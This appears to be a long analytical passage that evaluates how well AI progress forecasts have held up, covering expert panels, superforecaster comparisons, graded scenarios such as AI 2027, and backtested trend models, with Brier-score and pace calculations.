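The largest miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely reasons. Some considered the benchmark very hard and did not extrapolate its existing trend. Many others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because those would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. These respondents were partly forecasting disclosure, and they overestimated the companies' reluctance.

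On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that coding suited the new reasoning models, that companies were training specifically for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI agrees with all three arguments and is puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%. The many models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single system to solve slightly more than all of them together.

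A similar check would have helped some RE-Bench forecasters. The highest possible average across the seven tasks was about 1.82, according to figures on the survey page, but some people predicted higher averages. Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit.

### Risk levels and timelines

Respondents did worse on OpenAI's risk levels. The median probability was 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

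The 30% forecast accounted for most of the error. Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach "high" in that category either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the expert route was unlikely, and Epoch AI agrees. But these respondents overlooked how much a model could help a novice, and Epoch AI believes that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

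People who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI Futures Project points out that the respondents' median date for human-level machines was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The equal forecasting scores weaken that inference, because if people who expect human-level machines in 2028 and people who expect them in 2045 predict next year's benchmark results about equally well, those results are little evidence of which date is right. The main question is how much benchmark results reveal about progress towards human-level machines. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031,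 and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. They differ largely over that question, so both could predict the same score on FrontierMath.

Some of the AI Futures Project's staff did well, including Jonas Vollmer, who finished 10th of 413, and Thomas Larsen, who finished 16th. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who had forecast before o3, which shows how much the date of a forecast affected the ranking. These are only the staff who chose to put their names on the leaderboard. They beat the median by expecting a faster rise on Cybench and a slower rise in public concern about AI. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. In their worst forecasts, all three expected too much progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified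 and the other two on RE-Bench.

### The 2026 edition

The next survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, or how much AI tools help their users. Its questions cannot be settled until the year ends, but two of the measures have already changed a lot.

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 at the start of the year and had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 170 in December. Epoch AI reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

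The survey also asks how quickly METR's time horizon will double during 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At the start of the year, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months. The November figure comes from a new set of harder tasks. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks, so it could hardly have kept using them for the strongest models. If METR's estimates for the year mix old and new tasks, some of the measured growth could come from the change of tasks, and the organisers would have to decide how to treat it.

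### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population. Not everyone answers every time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports replies from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

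The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, shows how quickly a panel's forecasts can become outdated. The institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

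Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or one doubling every seven months over the eight and a half months that remained. At the 131-day doubling time that METR had estimated for 50% horizons, the 80% horizon would have reached about 5.8 hours. The median expert was therefore predicting a marked slowdown.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That measurement exceeded the public's median forecast and accounted for nearly nine tenths of the doublings the median expert expected by December.

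METR's November update puts the 50% horizon of the strongest public models at up to 27 hours. The best 80% horizon would have to be nearly eight times shorter to be no more than 3.5 hours. It would be only about four times shorter, or nearly 7 hours, with the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example of METR's curve. This conversion is rough because slopes differ between models and the tasks are new, but it suggests that all three medians for 2026 were too low.

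The panel also forecast when a system would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months.

### Early signs of the panel's accuracy

The institute intends to identify the panel's most accurate members and examine their views on other topics. So far, the evidence on accuracy comes from a few questions on which events moved faster than forecast.

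*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. The institute treats that score as a minimum for the 2026 result.

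The forecast of 14% was too low, but the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and each of the four best earlier models had solved one. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the forecast amounted to expecting about two correct answers. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each problem, its score will typically vary by about 12 points from one set of 15 to another.

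In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 put a 60% probability on AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assisting in a solution, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In November 2026, a proof made with AI appeared for one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

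A 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 for this outcome, while 81% gets 0.04 and 30% gets 0.49. These scores make the panel look slightly better than it was, because a person who says 60% by 2040 must have thought the chance of success by 2026 far lower. The outcome is also a single event, and it probably reflects the same rapid gains in AI reasoning as the programming result. Still, the time-horizon, programming and mathematics forecasts all erred in the same direction as forecasters did in 2021 and 2022. AI Digest's respondents did not repeat that error on most benchmarks in 2025, but we can't tell whether they are better forecasters than LEAP's experts, because the two groups answered different questions at different times.

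### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute at first misdescribed the panel's best-known early result. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

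The white paper and the institute's announcement presented these numbers as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios. In November 2025 readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected share is

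0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Her best answer is 26% if the organisers score by squared error, and 10%, the more likely of the two results, if they score by absolute error. Neither equals her 20% probability of rapid progress. Another panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to misjudge it, could also answer 26%. The reported average can't distinguish between these two views.

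The institute corrected the paper's wording to describe the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario. But nobody can determine how the respondents interpreted the question. It came with more than three pages of text, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has acknowledged misreading it.

The institute's researchers chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, and a later vote by the panel gives the institute something definite to score. One of them also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. The critics acknowledged that this question was only one of 18, but it came closest to what most readers wanted to know.

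Another objection was that no scenario covered progress slower than the "slow" one, which already included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected much less than that still had to divide all their votes among the three scenarios. The institute agreed that it should describe its results as "best matching" a scenario, since a panelist can choose the slow one without expecting everything in it.

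In the eighth wave, the institute again relied on the panel's future judgement, but asked for the probability of an event that will either happen or not. Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer was 80%. The majority could be wrong, so this is not the probability that artificial general intelligence will exist by then.

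### When AI would match superforecasters

In the fifth wave of LEAP, published in February 2026, the institute asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' result on ForecastBench, its running test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The institute already had a simple trend line for when AI would match superforecasters. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that the best model in their sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 would close in about a year and a quarter. They projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They also mentioned a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years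 to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. On questions drawn from prediction platforms, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no identified system had done before. Other systems had matched the superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series, where quick access to data helps AI systems most.

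The trend line therefore did better than any of the panel's medians, although the panelists answered later and with more information. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because the panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters, and the institute says its results fit parity better than a clear lead. Even so, 2030 or 2033 would be a good forecast only if systems that were level with the superforecasters in mid-2026 stopped improving for years.

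#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the facts behind several of the company's objections. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written after the fifth wave, lists doubts that panelists had raised. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps a machine. New AI systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually finish ahead by luck.

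If twenty systems each had an independent 10% chance of finishing above the superforecasters by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. In practice the figure is lower, because the systems answer many of the same questions and their luck is linked. Luck could still explain any single system's place at the top of the table, but it is a weaker explanation for the institute's finding that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary table for data questions.

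After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. That would understate human accuracy. But a reader of the 2025 results had pointed out that ForecastBench compares one AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which biases the comparison in the humans' favor. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. Nobody has measured the net effect of these two biases on ForecastBench.

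The company also questions whether AI systems forecast independently or repeat market prices. GPT-4.5 had followed the prices in its prompt almost exactly, and the July announcement did not discuss the problem. Dominus found no entry, including the superforecasters' median, that demonstrably beat the market price, so copying alone can't explain why the leading systems and the humans score about the same.

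Good Judgment cites outside evidence from a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they put 100% on a cut and the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such meeting provides very little evidence about skill.

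#### A comparison with current human forecasts

The strongest objection is that the human baseline is two years old. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

Metaculus avoids the problem by collecting human and machine forecasts on the same questions in the same season. It gives its professional forecasters a third of the questions in its bot tournament and hides their answers so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake these professionals by the middle of 2027.

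*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots has scored against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
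| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a 20-point gap means that one team gave the actual outcome 1.22 times as much probability as the other. A 0.26-point gap corresponds to a ratio of 1.003. The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and so was the change since spring. Good Judgment had cited earlier Metaculus results, in which the professionals led "by a large margin", but the 2026 seasons supersede that evidence.

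But the bots are not yet ahead of the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging forecasts helped only when the bots included were good.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, finishing first, second and fifth in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That result carries less weight, because luck as well as skill affects the rankings in a short contest with hundreds of entrants. Together, the Metaculus and ForecastBench results support the institute's claim of rough parity on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but neither tests AI systems on questions that take years to resolve.

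### Who changes their mind, and why

A contest produces a ranking, but a panel that asks the same people the same question again can also show how their beliefs change. This matters when the disputed events are decades away.

In the first and eighth waves of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. The institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

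| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of debate had not materially changed either group's view of extinction risk. The questions differ, but nine months of AI progress seem to have moved superforecasters more than argument did. Both groups could still be converging on a wrong answer.

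Because the institute matched each person's answers across surveys, it could also see changes that largely cancel out in the averages. While 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one. A fresh sample each time would have shown only the small net rise. Some of the changes in both directions must be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer to a hard question nine months apart. About a third of the original experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison, so the averages would be off if those who left had changed their minds differently from those who stayed.

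Forecasters' written explanations give their reasons, which sometimes change what a number means. Superforecasters' median date for AI winning on ForecastBench was 2028, the earliest of any group, but their explanations show that many expected an early win partly because they thought the test favoured machines. The median alone therefore overstates their opinion of AI's forecasting skill.

Individual forecasters sometimes explain publicly why they changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which undercut his belief that language models could not produce insights of their own. He had also come to think that people rely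 on intuition largely because they lack time for research, which an AI system can do in half an hour. One such system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds these systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he gives reasons that readers can check, which a survey median does not include.

Panels can also separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. If two experts forecast the share of working hours in which people will use AI, one might expect 20% and the other 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within a person is then 100. Their central forecasts are each 10 points from the mean, so the variance between people is also 100, half of the total of 200. LEAP's researchers found a roughly even split across their questions.

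The disagreement has little to do with profession. Only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not systematically more sceptical than people who build AI. About half of the variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so even if all the experts agreed on a central forecast, the overall standard deviation would fall by only about 29%.

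## Published scenarios and yearly predictions graded afterwards

Unlike forecasters on panels and in tournaments, who answer questions written by others, people who publish a scenario or a yearly list of predictions choose their own claims. They also rarely attach probabilities and often grade the results themselves. The most detailed attempt to score such predictions numerically is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which covers events up to the end of 2025.

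### Turning a story into a speed

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, with dated claims about benchmark scores, company finances, computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research. The project graded 15 quantitative predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. For a milestone with a date, the simplest calculation is

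pace = time the scenario allowed / time it took in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI got there in October. Counted in whole months, the rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, a pace of 33%. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the project's own figure was 44%. The same formula gives 44% if the clock starts in early April and "June" means about three weeks into the month, so reading one date slightly differently raises the grade by a third. Valuations also jump at funding rounds. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. A reader objected that this relied on private share trading, since official valuations were lower.

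When a prediction gives a score for a fixed date, we can compare the predicted rise with the actual one. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.19. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5. The multiplier can't show that the no-change forecast would have been closer, because it compares actual progress only with the scenario.

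The project put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and used that figure to shift the scenario's later dates. In AI 2027, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, which moves the start of that period to late 2027. The 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51, which moves the end to mid-2029. The project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the window further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

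This calculation assumes that one speed applies to the whole story. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that. Accurate predictions about the first would be weak evidence about the second. The scenario's writers themselves put limited weight on the method. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer, moved his date for automated coding only one month earlier because of it.

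### How 65% becomes 75% or 84%

The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaging across categories. The project calculated several averages this way, ranging from 58% to 66%. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace.

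Suppose, with invented numbers, that all seven computing predictions ran at 95% and the other eight, spread over four categories, ran at 55%. The average over the 15 predictions is 74%, while the average over the five categories is 63%.

The project prefers categories because its main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and it can track capability directly. This reason is sensible, and the choice lowered the project's own grade. But the 15 predictions are just the ones the writers included, and nobody fixed the weights before seeing the outcomes. The computing grades are also partly guesses. The project believes that nobody had trained a model with much more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but says it has "extremely wide uncertainty" about this.

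The time-horizon prediction has two grades because the project had produced two versions of it. METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the project's public graph, because the graph contained an error. The blogger titotal had criticised the graph and the modelling in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted a few mistakes and rejected most of the other criticism. The 1.04 is a grade for the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the public was told, because readers in 2025 could only act on the line they saw.

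Even the better grade may not last. The model's central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The record 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, so a path that matched reality at the end of 2025 had to double more than six times in a year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for the 50% horizon, and the rough conversion used earlier puts the 80% horizon at nearly 7 hours. Reaching 120 hours from there would take about four more doublings, or some fifteen months at METR's latest doubling time. Companies may have stronger systems that METR has not measured, but the publicly measured horizon has fallen well behind this path.

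### A revised starting point

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, received the lowest grade. By the project's figures, it advanced at 17% of the predicted pace. The team wrote AI 2027 before METR published its randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The team has since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the scenario's start.

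Suppose the writers believed in April 2025 that AI already made research 1.20 times as fast, and predicted 1.50 by December. Suppose they now think the figure was only 1.05 in April and 1.25 in December.

| Starting point | Actual rise | Predicted rise | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 17% |
| Revised estimate, 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |

Second Thoughts at first took the 17% to mean that uplift was 17% of what the writers had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the slope of the line was similar to what they expected, but that the whole line had shifted down. In another reply, he called the low grade "arguably" too harsh. He is right if the multiplier is supposed to measure speed, but the scenario also predicted the level of uplift at the end of 2025, and that prediction was too high whichever starting point we use. The uplift figures are the team's own estimates,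 based on a few studies and surveys, so the graders supplied both the prediction and most of the outcome in this category.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall grade in August to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. This grade isn't directly comparable with February's. The team dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench one, which would raise the average, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which would probably lower it. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal systems, and left out a prediction about China's leading company for lack of data. Some of the rise reflects faster progress, but readers can't tell how much from the published averages.

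### The State of AI Report's hits and misses

A simpler way to grade predictions is to count how many came true. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later its writers leave the original wording unchanged, grade each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, and publish a one-line reason. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

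A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the writers predicted that opposition to data centres would grow in the United States and affect the 2026 elections. It became a campaign issue, but they could not show the effect on results, so they marked it partial in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. On a prediction market with the same wording, it would have resolved "no". The treatment of partials makes a large difference, especially for the latest batch:

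| Predictions made in | Number | Partials count as misses | Partials count as half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

We also can't tell from the record how skilled the writers are, because they never published probabilities. If they had believed each prediction was 50% likely, 33 hits in 69 would be almost perfect calibration, with a Brier score of 0.25. If they had been 90% sure of each, their Brier score would be 0.43, which is very poor. The writers say most of their predictions concern unusual events, so a coin flip is the wrong standard. That may be so, and a less ambitious list would have produced a higher hit rate with no more insight.

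The writers scored higher on products and company behaviour (75%, with half credit for partly correct predictions) than on investment and geopolitics (38% each). The last two categories have only four predictions each, so one different verdict could change either score by up to 25 points.

They say their misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Under the AI Futures Project's method, this prediction would have had a pace of about 0.25, because something expected within one year took four. Hit-or-miss grading doesn't distinguish an event that came late from one that never happened, while a pace multiplier never records a failure as long as the event eventually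 happens. Hit-or-miss grading is more useful for a reader who has to act within the year.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in AI Digest's 2025 survey and now works at METR, published her 2026 forecasts in January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave numbers, dates and, for many items, a range. Her median for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, almost exactly on the existing trend.

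By March she thought the first number was far too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous record of 4 hours 49 minutes. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. She warned that the 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. She also warned that METR might struggle to build harder tasks.

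METR did build harder tasks, and in November it measured public models at up to 27 hours. If the year ends there, her January median will be wrong by about a sixth of a doubling and her March guess by nearly two, so the revision will have made her forecast worse. The comparison is imperfect because the March guess was about tasks like METR's old ones, on which the same models might score higher. Still, she raised her median more than fourfold in response to one very uncertain measurement.

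In November the index record was 174, already five points above her forecast. She gave no range for the index, so we can't tell how surprising that miss should be to her.

She also listed five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones at about 20%. In August she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence, where two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the work. Of the easier tasks, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the olympiad's hardest problem, and could probably make a simple visual novel. They had not quite managed a coherent four-minute video. It was unclear whether they had organised a child's birthday party. Fable's assessment was that this had probably happened without being documented, and Sol's was different. AI systems had not managed four of the harder tasks, including planning a wedding.

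The fifth was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had already solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not yet explain the work well enough to write the paper. Her prediction was mainly about the mathematics, and she considered it "beaten in spirit".

Her score depends heavily on whether the paper counts. If nothing on the lists changes before the end of December, three easier tasks will count as done. Her average Brier score would then be 0.16 if the paper doesn't count, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities. If the paper does count, her score would be 0.22, close to the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

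Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In the same month, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of its scenario's speed. Both can be right, because they started from different expectations. Cotra adds that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI systems.

### Who grades, and against what

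Outsiders who graded AI 2027 were, if anything, more generous than its own forecasters, who had an interest in the result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario after six months, a pace of roughly 83%. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg with no link to the project, follows 53 predictions and rated 27 of them confirmed, ahead or on track in April. That is 51% of the total, or 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. The other 22 were rated "emerging" or "not yet testable". The tracker uses the project's own grades as a reference point, so it isn't a fully independent check.

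Loose wording is a bigger problem than bias. AI 2027 describes models that companies update "frequently". The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, counted this prediction as right, but a reader who took the word to mean daily or weekly training gave it a B. The scenario puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the project reported a real lead of zero to two months without saying which company had it. Other readers asked on the project's blog how predictions about a model called Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no known system came near the time horizon that the project's graph gave it. The project also counted its forecast about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. One reader replied that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the higher level.

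The missing probabilities matter most for AI 2027, because a scenario can be a writer's best guess or a warning about a plausible fast case. Responding to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of rival predictions, one of the AI 2027 team said that the scenario was roughly an 80th-percentile forecast for how aggressive progress would be. He agreed with most of the sceptic's list as a median case, so he should have expected a pace below 1. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the milestone the scenario dates to March 2027, was 2030. At constant speed, that corresponds to a pace of about 0.4, so progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was faster than his median implied.

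There is still a good case for grading in public. Most people who write about the future of AI never check what they wrote, and a reader on the project's blog called the 65% more useful than the original prediction. Because the project published its spreadsheet, its alternative averages and its reasons for choosing between them, Second Thoughts could find the 17% and argue that the 65% mostly reflected measures with little direct bearing on real-world capabilities. The State of AI Report's record lists 23 failures that few people would otherwise remember. Graded scenarios are a selected sample, though, because those that failed early find fewer readers to grade them. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 gets attention, for instance in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, partly because much of it held up.

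### Making the records comparable

A grade of 65% or 57% can't show whether another forecaster would have done better, because that comparison requires both to answer the same questions on the same day. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and AI Digest's respondents forecast 88% by December. They missed by 10.5 and 7.1 points respectively, but the respondents' smaller error doesn't make them better forecasters, since they were predicting a later date and scores had more time to rise.

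Partial versions of such a contest exist. In April 2025, the company FutureSearch forecast the same superhuman-coder milestone as the AI 2027 team, using its own versions of the team's models. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its median was the latest, at 2032. The AI 2027 forecasters moved their estimates towards that date during 2025, then shifted them about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, and FutureSearch shifted to 2031. It will be unclear for years which side was closer, but if each published a probability for every year, those forecasts could be scored as each year ended.

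A small Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, covers some of the scenario's claims. Traders there at one point gave a 9% chance to China nationalising its AI research, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. The project's August review found no sign of it. If that holds until the market closes, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.008. AI 2027 has no score for this claim because it gave no probability.

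*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This is a useful safeguard because readers of *How did Leo do?*, another evaluation of the essays, disagreed most about the verdict that Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect open-source models to fade.

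The State of AI Report comes closest to being able to score its predictions against its readers'. Its 2026 edition made nine predictions for 2027, and readers can vote on them in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). It could compare the two on all nine next year if its writers published their own probabilities, closed the vote on a fixed date and asked an outsider to decide the results.

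## Testing trend extrapolation on past AI data

We can backtest a statistical trend model immediately by fitting it to data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. We have to wait for the outcomes to grade a scenario or a survey. Backtesting is the closest equivalent in AI forecasting to the M competitions' tests on hidden data, but it uses dozens of AI models rather than thousands of time series.

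### From a release date to a benchmark score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting how well the best AI model of a given date would score on a benchmark. Three predict from the model's release date and three from the logarithm of the computing used to train it.

The simplest route goes directly from the input x to the score:

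score = σ(a·x + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The function σ is an S-curve. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at 1, which suits a benchmark whose scores cannot exceed 100%.

The longer route passes through an intermediate measure of general ability, z:

z = c·x + d, then score = σ(e·z + f)

The researchers tried two versions of z. One is the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. As in chess, a model gains more points for beating a highly rated opponent. The other is the first principal component, the weighted mix of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ. Earlier researchers had found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

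The straight line uses only frontier models, those for which no earlier (or less heavily trained) model had scored higher. The S-curve uses every model, assuming ability translates into scores the same way for weak and strong models.

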